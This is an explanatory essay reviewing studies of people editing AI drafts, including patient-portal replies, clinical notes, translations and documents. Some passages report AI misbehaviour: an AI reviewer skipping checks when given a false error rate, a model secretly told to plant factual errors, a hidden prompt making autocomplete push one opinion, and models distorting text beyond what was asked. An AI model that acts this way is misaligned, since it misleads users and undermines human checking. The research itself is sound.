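For the child with ketoacidosis, the first term is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. If 15 of 20 unaided physicians would have missed it too, δ is zero and the draft did no harm. If only five would have missed it, δ is 50 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that a physician's review is a weak safeguard against a faulty draft, because that conclusion depends only on the first term. Judging whether a clinic is safer with or without drafts requires both terms.

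*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, a study from another field, does compare editing AI drafts with writing from scratch. In it, 30 beginners produced audio descriptions for five short videos, writing some from scratch and editing AI drafts for the others. There were two kinds of draft: weaker ones from a bare request to describe the scene, and better ones from a prompt that included professional guidelines. In one cooking video, the words "1/2 tsp baking powder" appeared prominently on the screen, but both AI drafts left them out. Of the 16 people who described that video from scratch, 14 included the baking powder, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and only one of the six who edited the weaker one.

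So people working from a draft overlooked something that nearly everyone noticed when they had to decide for themselves what to say. Across all the videos, people made about 11 deletions per session in the weaker drafts, compared with one in the better drafts, and this extra work may have distracted them from asking what was missing. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose this example after the fact. Still, a doctor who is focused on cutting a wordy draft and softening its tone could easily miss an omission in the same way.

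People editing the audio descriptions also anchored on the draft's wording. One participant noticed that the draft didn't mention a character hiding behind a clothes hanger and added this detail, but kept the draft's term "the woman" for Rapunzel. Editors mostly failed to correct errors that they could find only by looking closely. A draft for an origami video told the viewer to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it.

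In return, the drafts saved time. On the cooking and animation videos, people took 14 minutes with the better drafts and 38 minutes from scratch. Those with the better drafts kept about 93 per cent of what the AI had supplied, by a measure that counts timing as well as words.

### Drafts in daily use

Doctors in real clinics have saved much less time than that. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties, who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58 per cent of replies, but in more than half of those they deleted or replaced nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept 10 per cent or more of the AI's text.

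| | Blank reply | Draft, under 10% kept | Draft, 10% or more kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Seconds from opening the message to starting the reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds writing or editing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Seconds in total | 157 | 171 | 153 |
| Words in the reply | 34 | 37 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing than those who started from a blank reply, but 19 seconds more on reading beforehand. The difference in total time was not significant. These figures are medians, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the total time.

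At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading a 53-word draft once takes 13 of the 19 seconds, which leaves six seconds to compare it with the patient's record. This is only a rough estimate, because some clinicians will have checked while they edited, and they could choose to use drafts mainly for simple messages. Still, it suggests that few of them checked each statement in the draft separately.

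The longer replies may benefit patients if the additional 20 words contained explanation or sympathy that the patient wanted. In one exchange, the edit plainly improved the reply. A patient had asked about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft advised waiting three weeks. The clinician's edited reply expressed some sympathy about the stomach flu, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what would happen if the result was high.

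Doctors' use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. Neurologists started from the draft 95 per cent of the time and oncologists 21 per cent, although they all got drafts from the same general prompts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the way doctors used and edited the drafts as a sign that the drafts are safe, but they did not count errors in the replies. The experiment near Baltimore shows that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its error.

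Results at other hospitals are mixed. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message and warns that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

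Lijo's approach can be used to weigh a time saving like NYU's against the added errors. If a draft saves 20 seconds a message but adds one uncaught error in every hundred messages, the hospital gains 33 minutes for each additional error. The drafts are then worth using only if an uncaught error takes less than 33 minutes to put right. A typo may well take less, but a missed blood clot certainly takes more. Nobody can do this calculation for a real hospital yet, because the studies that timed doctors did not count errors, and the experiment that counted errors had no group working without AI drafts.

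### Which drafts doctors use

Doctors seem to reject many of the worst drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied message threads from Stanford Health Care, each containing the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply. Physicians and researchers listed the kinds of error they knew from such drafts. A language model then went through 1,000 threads and proposed more, which a physician reviewed. The final list has 59 kinds of error in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication, privacy, accessibility and bias.

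They then had a language model look for these errors in 1,570 other drafts, showing it clinicians' past replies to similar messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, while the 1,438 they discarded averaged 0.69. The used drafts were much less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, to greet the patient by the wrong name or to contain another patient's data.

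A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used: failing to send the patient for urgent care, to say what to do if symptoms got worse, or to consider another diagnosis. Chen and colleagues had expected this because they thought doctors would reject drafts with obvious flaws but overlook faulty clinical reasoning. But the evidence is weak, because the used drafts contained only 36 errors in all, and each of these increases could be due to just one or two of them.

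The model that looked for errors was also far from perfect. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, while the model found errors in 36, and the two agreed completely on the errors in only half the drafts. These errors were in the drafts, and the study doesn't show how many of them doctors corrected before sending the replies.

### How much doctors would have to rewrite

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the editing load without observing anyone edit. They had clinicians answer patient messages from a large American hospital and had language models draft replies to the same messages. Another model, trained for the task, then checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Matching content could stay, content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition an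 editor would have to make, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion.

This gives two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that could stay, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered. The score combines them as

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

Three small models with no special guidance averaged 7 per cent for P and 26 per cent for R, and the score was about 0.1. To turn a draft into the clinician's reply, an editor would have had to delete nearly all of it and write three-quarters of the reply from scratch. The drafts did better on broad themes, such as whether a reply offered an assessment or a plan, but did poorly on questions to the patient.

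Asking questions is important in medicine because a patient's message often lacks the fact that decides the answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant. A more capable model might ask the same question, but no model can get the answer from a record that does not contain it.

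According to Dartmouth's account, physicians may spend more time editing such drafts than they would need to write the reply, but the team has not yet measured editing time. The score also assumes that the doctor insists on the reply she would have written herself. Two doctors would often answer the same patient differently, and a doctor who sees a reasonable draft may accept points she would not have made. She would then edit less than the score predicts, and the number of words she changes would not show whether the draft was good enough or had anchored her.

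Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, but that correcting three-quarters of a long draft may be slower than starting over. He guesses that drafts help substantially when doctors have to edit less than 30 per cent of the content. By that standard, the drafts worked well for the Dutch replies that kept some of their text, but most replies kept none.

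### What doctors add to clinical notes

Doctors also edit notes that AI drafts for the patient's record. The software, called an ambient scribe, listens to the consultation and writes it up. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the draft and final versions of 200 such notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. They divided the changes into 713 edits, each of which could concern more than one thing.

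| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Choice of medical or everyday terms, abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

These clinicians mostly changed facts, whereas the headline editors in Ding and colleagues' experiment mostly made small changes to wording. One example edit replaces "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra with 500 mg. Another narrows "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which makes a correct statement more precise. Guo and colleagues included only notes that clinicians had edited, so their figures don't measure how many notes went into the record unedited or how many errors remained in the edited ones.

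Omissions are the errors most likely to remain. In a second experiment described by Biro and Ratwani, a physician and a researcher playing the patient read scripts of real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The 44 resulting drafts contained 127 errors, of which omissions were the most common type. The physicians took nearly four and a half minutes to correct each note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors.

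A doctor can catch a wrong dose by comparing the draft with the record, but a note that omits an allergy still reads well, and she has to remember the allergy or think to ask about it before she can notice the omission. The fault in the ketoacidosis draft was also an omission, and everything it said about stomach viruses may have been true.

Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in the portal experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each, though one might expect omissions to be much harder to catch. The experiment included only four errors, so the similar rates could be a coincidence of which four the researchers picked.

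AI checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues gave several checkers pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single planted error. The checkers gave the faulty note the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when something was missing. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. A second model that checks a hospital's drafts therefore helps least with omissions, the errors that scribes make most often.

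### How much checking is worthwhile

Doctors may let errors through without being careless. In a mathematical model in Lijo's paper, even a perfectly rational reader lets some through, and a reader who overestimates the AI lets through many more.

The model treats checking as a search. A draft has an error with probability q. If there is one, the reader needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The first minute of checking therefore catches the most errors and each later minute catches fewer. An error that the reader finds takes R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, usually of somebody else's time. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

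V + q[R(1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c·e^(−V/κ)].

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected cost elsewhere, which is the case while (q/κ)(c − R)e^(−V/κ) is greater than 1. Setting this expression equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile, so the reader should send the draft unchecked if errors are rarer than that. If they are more common, she should check until the chance that an error remains falls to q†.

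Suppose a doctor needs one minute on average to find an error (κ = 1) and two minutes to repair it (R = 2), and a missed error counts as a loss of two hours (c = 120). These figures are illustrative, but the value of q comes from the portal experiment, where 22 per cent of drafts were faulty. The threshold is then 1/118, or 0.85 per cent, and the best checking time is ln(0.22 × 118), or about 3.3 minutes. The table shows what happens if the doctor is wrong about how often the AI errs.

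| Share of drafts the doctor believes to be faulty | Minutes of checking | Drafts sent with an error | Total cost per draft, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (correct) | 3.3 | 0.85% | 4.7 |
| 11% | 2.6 | 1.7% | 5.0 |
| 2.2% | 0.95 | 8.5% | 11.4 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 22% | 26.4 |

A doctor who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are checks each reply for less than a minute and sends ten times as many faulty replies as a colleague who knows the true rate. With 50 messages a day, she finishes about two hours earlier than her colleague but sends four faulty replies a day, compared with one every two or three days. She sees no sign of this in her own working day, because the consequences fall on her patients and on whoever treats them next.

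A physician who checks drafts might come to trust them too much, because she learns about errors mainly by catching them. A physician who caught a third of the errors in the portal experiment would have noticed one or two faulty drafts in 18, and would reasonably have put the error rate at about 7 per cent.

The physicians may have trusted the AI too much, but their results could also mean that they saw little harm in missing an error. Under the same illustrative assumptions, a reader who misses two-thirds of errors spends about 24 seconds checking a draft. That would be the best choice for someone who believed that only 1.3 per cent of drafts were faulty, or for someone who knew that 22 per cent were faulty but considered a missed error no worse than losing nine minutes. In a simulation, a missed error harms no patient. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some physicians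 the true error rate or giving some of them more reason to care.

The model also implies that better AI can save a doctor time without making her patients safer, because she checks the drafts less. Suppose the share of faulty drafts falls from 22 to 2.2 per cent and the doctor knows it. Her best checking time falls from 3.3 minutes to just under a minute, and she still lets 0.85 per cent of drafts through with an error. If she kept checking for 3.3 minutes out of habit, that share would fall to 0.085 per cent, but under the model's assumptions the extra checking would not be worth her time.

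Further improvements in the drafts benefit the patient only once errors are rarer than the threshold, and by then the doctor has stopped checking. To be 95 per cent confident that errors are that rare, a hospital would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

### Where the model fits badly

For medical messages, the formula's weakest assumption is that κ is the same for every error. A missing diagnosis may take much longer to find than a typo, which takes seconds. If κ is five minutes and everything else is unchanged, the best checking time rises to 8.2 minutes, and 4.2 per cent of drafts still go out with an error. At 50 messages a day, that is nearly seven hours of checking, more than any doctor has time for. The formula also assumes that a long enough search always succeeds, but a doctor who does not think of ketoacidosis can reread a paragraph about stomach viruses many times without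 finding the error.

Lijo shows that some of the conclusions depend on these assumptions. With other relationships between time and detection, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate. But under any such relationship, a reader who trusts the AI too much checks for no longer than one who trusts it the right amount, and lets through at least as many errors.

Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so the result is not direct evidence about doctors or other people. The reviewer, a version of Claude, received short briefs with nine figures from companies' financial reports and could look up each figure. The instructions said that each lookup would take three minutes and that each error let through would waste ten hours. In one part of the experiment, 30 per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figure through when the instructions gave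 the true rate. When they gave the rate as 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs.

That agrees with the prediction about misplaced trust. The prediction about gradual checking was less accurate, because the reviewer nearly always looked up either every figure or none. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help much. It often remarked that the 3 per cent was unverified and then checked nothing. But it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors escaped only when it had not looked.

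### Making errors easier to find

If this holds for doctors too, making the search shorter will help more than telling them to be careful. Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines. Highlighting would probably have helped doctors catch the typo, but not the omission in the case of the child with ketoacidosis, because software can't highlight a sentence that isn't there. It might even have drawn attention away from the omission.

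A list works better for finding omissions, at least for machines. Fox and colleagues had an AI checker first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. In its simplest form, this method caught 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of complete ones. The best of the ordinary checkers caught 8 per cent at about the same rate of false alarms. The list method still missed most omissions, but it replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific questions about whether each fact is there. A doctor could also use such a list, although reading it takes time and it may be incomplete.

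Doctors could also decide on the main point of their reply before opening the draft. Some of Lai and colleagues' participants did this on their own with summaries, and *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* proposes holding back the draft until the describer has watched the video once. A physician who has written "possible ketoacidosis, call now" in a notes field would not accept a draft that discusses only stomach viruses. This step would take up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

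None of this changes what the model drafts the next day, and the clinicians in the Dutch hospital could not see or change the prompts. Hospitals can use doctors' replies to train the model, as Seegmiller and colleagues did with 144,000 earlier exchanges. Dartmouth reports that adapting the models to the way physicians write reduced the estimated editing by 26 per cent. But if a hospital uses messages that began as AI drafts, it will also train the model on any errors its doctors missed.

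## Editing in turns with the model, from translation to shared documents

A doctor who corrects an error in a finished AI draft has to make any other changes that follow from it herself. In interactive editing, the model revises or continues the text after each correction. Translators have been comparing this with post-editing, in which a person corrects a finished draft, for longer than anyone else. Unlike the clerk with her parcel notice, they can check the model's text against the original on the screen.

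### How interactive translation works

In interactive machine translation, the system first proposes a complete translation of a sentence. The translator reads from the beginning and corrects the first wrong word. The system keeps the prefix (everything up to and including the correction) and replaces the rest with the most probable continuation, given the original sentence and the prefix. The translator reads on and repeats the process until the sentence is right.

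Suppose a French delivery company writes, "Le livreur a laissé votre colis au gardien, dans sa loge." A *gardien* can be a caretaker or a goalkeeper, and a *loge* can be a caretaker's office or a performer's dressing room. The system translates this as "The driver left your parcel with the goalkeeper, in his dressing room." The translator replaces "goalkeeper" with "caretaker", and the system changes the ending to "in his office".

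These invented probabilities show why one correction fixes two errors.

| End of the sentence | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper, in his dressing room | 45% | – |
| caretaker, in his office | 30% | 75% |
| goalkeeper, in his office | 15% | – |
| caretaker, in his dressing room | 10% | 25% |

The correction rules out every translation that does not begin with the prefix, and the remaining ones share all the probability. If x is the original sentence and h the prefix, the system looks for

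ŷ = arg max p(y|x), over all translations y that begin with h.

In post-editing, the translator would have had to notice the dressing room and change it herself. This method relies on the effect that worried people in the interviews about summaries, where one change leads to others. But she has to read the new ending, which may contain a new mistake. And if she notices only at the end of a long sentence that the second word was wrong, correcting it may change everything she has approved after it.

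### What professional translators gained and lost

*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) found that post-editing saved time and improved quality in three language pairs. Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) then compared post-editing with interactive translation in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*. They hired 16 professional freelancers to translate from French to English and another 16 to translate from English to German. Each translated about 3,000 words of software text, medical text and news, using post-editing for some sentences and interactive translation for others.

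In the interactive mode, the system's best translation appeared in grey, and up to four suggestions popped up at the cursor. Shading marked the words of the original that the translation had covered so far. This helps people find omissions, because untranslated words stay unshaded.

Interactive translation was slower than post-editing. The researchers estimated that a sentence took 54.6 seconds instead of 46.0 from French to English, and 63.3 instead of 51.8 from English to German. All the translators were familiar with post-editing, but none had used the interactive system before. Many thought they could have been as fast with practice.

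Six professional raters then compared the translations. From French to English, the interactive translations were slightly but significantly better, with an estimated 53 per cent chance of winning a comparison, against 47 per cent for post-editing. From English to German, there was no significant difference. The system's German was much worse than its English, and the more the translators changed it, the better the result. With the better French-to-English drafts, heavy editing was associated with lower quality. Lai and colleagues' results for summaries and Ding and colleagues' results for headlines also suggested that editing improves a text most when the draft is poor.

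Green and colleagues also tested how well the system could learn from the corrections. After the experiment, they adjusted it using the first three sentences on each screen. They then counted how many edits per 100 words were needed to turn its translations of the other two sentences into the translators' versions. The table gives the results for English to German.

| Edits needed per 100 words | Interactive | Post-editing |
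|---|---|---|
| Original system | 44.05 | 41.05 |
| After learning from the corrected texts | 43.99 | 40.34 |
| After also learning from the interactive logs | 42.35 | – |

The researchers conclude that a system learns more from interactive corrections, since the total gain was 1.7 edits, compared with 0.7 for post-editing. But nearly all of the interactive gain came from the logs, mainly from information about which words of the translation matched which words of the original. The corrected texts alone added almost nothing. Green and colleagues did not have this matching information for post-editing, although they say a separate program could have supplied it. From French to English, the corrected texts alone did help, reducing the edits needed from 28.3 to 27.0, and the logs reduced them further to 26.4.

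The system often learned professional usage. Before the adjustment, it translated *une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure* as "previous chemotherapy line". Afterwards it wrote "one line of chemotherapy before", as two of the translators had. The adjustment took about six minutes, so a system could learn from a translator's work in the morning and produce better drafts that afternoon. This would let her steer the system in a way the Dutch clinicians could not, since they were unable to change the prompts behind their drafts.

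### Translation with language models

The 2014 system built sentences from a table of stored phrases. Each time the translator made a change, it had to repeat its search and reject translations that did not begin with the prefix. Users found it sluggish if this took more than about 300 milliseconds. A language model can continue from any prefix without a special search, because it always writes by adding to the text so far.

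Language models also let a translator describe what she wants changed, instead of correcting the first wrong word. *CHORUS* (2026) designs a way for professional translators to work with several AI agents. But a model may respond to a comment by rewriting the whole sentence, including words the translator had already approved.

More detailed comments can make the result worse. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, gave seven models feedback on translations in six language directions. The feedback always contained the same score, main problem and recommendation, but its form and the amount of supporting detail varied. Compact feedback produced better revisions than detailed feedback in all 42 combinations of model and direction. On an automatic quality scale, the original translations averaged 83.46, revisions after compact feedback 83.30, and revisions after detailed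 feedback 80.67. A second pass without feedback improved the original translations slightly.

The feedback came from an automatic evaluator, so a professional's comments might have been more useful. A drop of almost three points still suggests the models damaged sentences that were fine. In interactive translation, a correction can change only the words after it, because the system has to keep the prefix.

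### An editor that shows each change

Assistants that edit documents on request usually have no such protection. In a chat, the model typically replies with a complete new version, and the writer has to work out what changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 professionals, of whom 17 per cent said they copied the new version verbatim. Far more worked parts of it into their own draft by hand.

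Laban and colleagues built an editor called InkSync in which GPT-4 returned a list of changes instead of a new text. Each item gave the exact words to replace, the new words, and whether the change added information. InkSync crossed out the old words, showed the new ones beside them, and made the change only if the writer accepted it. If the old words were not in the document, it discarded the change.

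Suppose the clerk asks for a warmer notice. InkSync might suggest replacing "Hello" with "Dear Ms Novak", and "on 21 May" with "on the morning of 21 May". It would flag "morning" as unverified. She could click for suggested web searches, but to check the time for a parcel she would need the carrier's record. After she accepted a change, an audit view would still highlight the words that came from the model, so a colleague could check them later.

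In the first of two experiments, 52 people corrected and personalized emails from a fictional travel agency, each using three of six versions of the editor. People who could accept changes inside the document edited faster than those who worked by hand, who in turn were faster than those who copied suggestions from an ordinary chat. Participants rated their control at 4.3 out of 5 both with InkSync's chat and when editing by hand, and at 3.9 with ordinary chat. But major factual errors appeared in 14.8 per cent of emails written with some kind of chat, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

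The second experiment tested the warnings and searches. Laban and colleagues secretly instructed the model to add subtle factual errors to about half its suggestions. They chose destinations that their 35 American participants were unlikely to know well, such as Madagascar. Participants kept out 23.4 per cent of the false changes without the aids and 43.5 per cent with them.

The paper's summary describes this as 44 per cent fewer inaccurate edits, but the number of these edits that people accepted fell only from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, about a quarter. People did the unaided task first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain part of the improvement. When another participant audited an email whose writer had used the aids, the writer and auditor together stopped or flagged 73 per cent of the inaccurate edits. A second reader with a marked-up text therefore seems to help a great deal,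 although someone still has to correct the flagged errors.

Writers made about two checks per email, each taking 44 seconds on average. The checks took up roughly a minute and a half of a five-minute session, and more than half the false changes still got through. The warnings also covered only added information. If the model proposed deleting the sentence about returns, the clerk would see it crossed out but would get no warning.

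### Changes nobody asked for

Marking edits is more important if models alter things that people wanted to keep. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this on 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after getting an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to fixing only the grammar.

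The students typically changed how often they used each part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Models told to make only minimal edits used 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives. The essays also shifted in the same direction, becoming more impersonal and often more approving of self-driving cars.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready. It removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so the argument now contradicts itself. The new sentence is grammatical, so a writer who only proofread the result could easily miss the error.

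The averages are harder to interpret than this example. The models were given an expert's advice on improving the essay as well as an instruction to change little, so some of the larger changes may have been attempts to follow the advice. The students are also an imperfect standard, since some may have left weak sentences alone to save effort.

People may also be content with a text that no longer expresses their views. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without access did, but were about as satisfied. They were also more likely to hand in a neutral essay. But they chose how much to use the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

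Changing a single word can matter as much as reversing an argument. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one report, a lung disease was a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but the paraphrase presented it as the actual explanation. The clerk would have the same problem if "should arrive on 21 May" became "will arrive on 21 May".

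The models changed the degree of certainty in 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases and 24 to 38 per cent of the medical ones. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Another model rated these changes, and people often disagree about such small differences, but its ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did. Changing the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

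Excessive editing is easier to measure in computer code than in prose, where nobody can say exactly how much a model should have changed. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One program needed only one changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed all the tests.

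Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced unnecessary changes by about a third on average. It also raised the share of repaired programs that worked by 2.3 percentage points. Writers can add a similar line, though the essays show that a model may not follow it.

### Damage over many edits

Small changes can accumulate when a model keeps working on its own output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation and rewriting altered phrases and facts, gradually moving the text away from the original. In Belem and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. If every paraphrase had carried an independent risk of 20 per cent, the figure would have reached 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), so some sentences are probably more prone to this than others. In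 the scientific texts, most of the shift happened in the first paraphrase.

InkSync's lead researcher, now at Microsoft, ran the largest test of long documents with two colleagues. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. The researchers asked a model to make an edit and then reverse it, for example to split a ledger by type of expense and then merge the parts in date order. A perfect model would return the original. They repeated this for ten round trips, or 20 edits, and used a program for each field to measure how much of the content had survived.

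| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |

Most documents declined in sudden drops, although the averages fell steadily. About 80 per cent of the loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points, while others left the document almost intact. This makes spot checks unreliable. Only 14 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs contained a large failure after two edits, so somebody who checked only the first round trip and found nothing wrong would have missed most of the later failures.

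The weaker models mostly lost content by deleting it. The strongest ones more often left an item in place but made it wrong, which is harder to notice because nothing seems to be missing. Longer documents also fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 per cent of those ten times as long. Giving models basic tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse.

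Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says these figures come from a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that commercial products can add their own checks. Python code was almost undamaged. Results also improved greatly in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and models released since the spring of 2026 probably lose less.

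### Why marked changes, small steps and undo help

Marking changes shows the reader where to look. This is most useful for deletions, because a clean new draft contains no trace of a missing sentence. But if the model has rewritten every sentence, the whole page is marked and the reader might as well read it all afresh. Smaller changes are easier to review. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced programmers to compare 100 pairs of working code repairs. Where the programmers had a clear preference, they found the repair with fewer unnecessary changes easier to review 95 per cent of the time.

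Each rewrite also undoes some of the earlier checking. Suppose the clerk has checked all 20 sentences of a returns policy and then makes five further requests. If the model rewrites four sentences at random each time, about a third of the sentences she checked will remain unchanged (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), compared with 77 per cent if it rewrites one each time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If the changes are marked, she has 20 rewritten sentences to read in the first case and five in the second. Otherwise, she has to reread the whole policy after every request because she cannot tell which sentences changed.

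Undo restores the exact earlier text because the software has kept a copy. Asking the model to put a passage back is less reliable because the model has to write it again. Half the edits in the test by Laban, Schnabel and Neville were requests to reverse an earlier edit, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 3 per cent in a single round trip of an edit and its reversal. Some of that loss happened in the first edit, but a saved copy would have restored everything. Undo is most useful after small steps. If one request changed ten things and the writer dislikes one, undoing the request loses the other nine.

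*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary chat with AI comments attached to particular passages. With attached comments, writers made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership, but they reported more mental effort. Writers in a hurry may prefer to avoid that effort, and InkSync's chat panel had a button for accepting all the changes at once.

### Making the writer act first

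Some designs remove that shortcut. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes tools that produce text only while the writer keeps taking part. In one, the writer asks a chatbot for a revision and gets an empty box with a few short suggestions, like those on a phone keyboard. She then builds the revision herself by tapping suggestions or typing.

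In their example, a Wikipedia editor wants a more engaging introduction to an article about a book. After "presents", the tool offers "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three are exaggerated, so she stops to read the rest of the article, decides what is interesting about the book and types "a structured". If the tool had given her a finished draft, she might have left "a revolutionary" in.

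Arnold and Kim's other design just highlights words that the writer might want to change. Pointing at a highlighted word shows a hint of an alternative, but only the writer can edit the text.

They suggest measuring such tools by an amplification ratio, the information in the text the system produces divided by the information the person supplies. Suppose a notice contains 50 bits of information. A clerk who picks one of three finished notices supplies at most 1.58 bits, for a ratio of about 32. If she builds the notice with ten choices among three phrases, she supplies up to 15.8 bits and the ratio falls to about 3. The ratio measures how much she decides but not whether she decides correctly, so a notice with a low ratio could still have the wrong date.

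Arnold and Kim accept that these tools are slower by design, but they have tried them only informally and have not measured the time. Interactive translation took 19 to 22 per cent longer per sentence, which gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. That estimate may be too low, because those translators could insert the system's whole translation with one key. The extra time is easier to justify for a contract than for a parcel notice. It also does not guarantee attention, since a hurried writer can still tap through the suggestions without considering them.

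## Auto-complete that carries an opinion or a mistake

Arnold and Kim want tools that wait for the writer to act, and auto-completion already does. The writer can also refuse any suggestion by typing something else. Auto-completion seems to leave the writer more in charge than any other way of controlling AI-written text.

Several experiments have tested that impression with deliberately faulty assistants. Some of the assistants took one side in a public debate, and another made spelling and grammar mistakes.

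### An assistant with a view on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans whether social media is good for society. Participants replied in at least five sentences on an imitation Reddit page. A third of them wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep writing.

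The assistant gave half of these people suggestions arguing that social media is good, and gave the other half suggestions arguing that it is bad. The researchers did this by adding a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input. The model still followed writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 per cent of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

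Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence in the finished posts took. People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is bad in 38 per cent of their sentences and that it is good in 28 per cent. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

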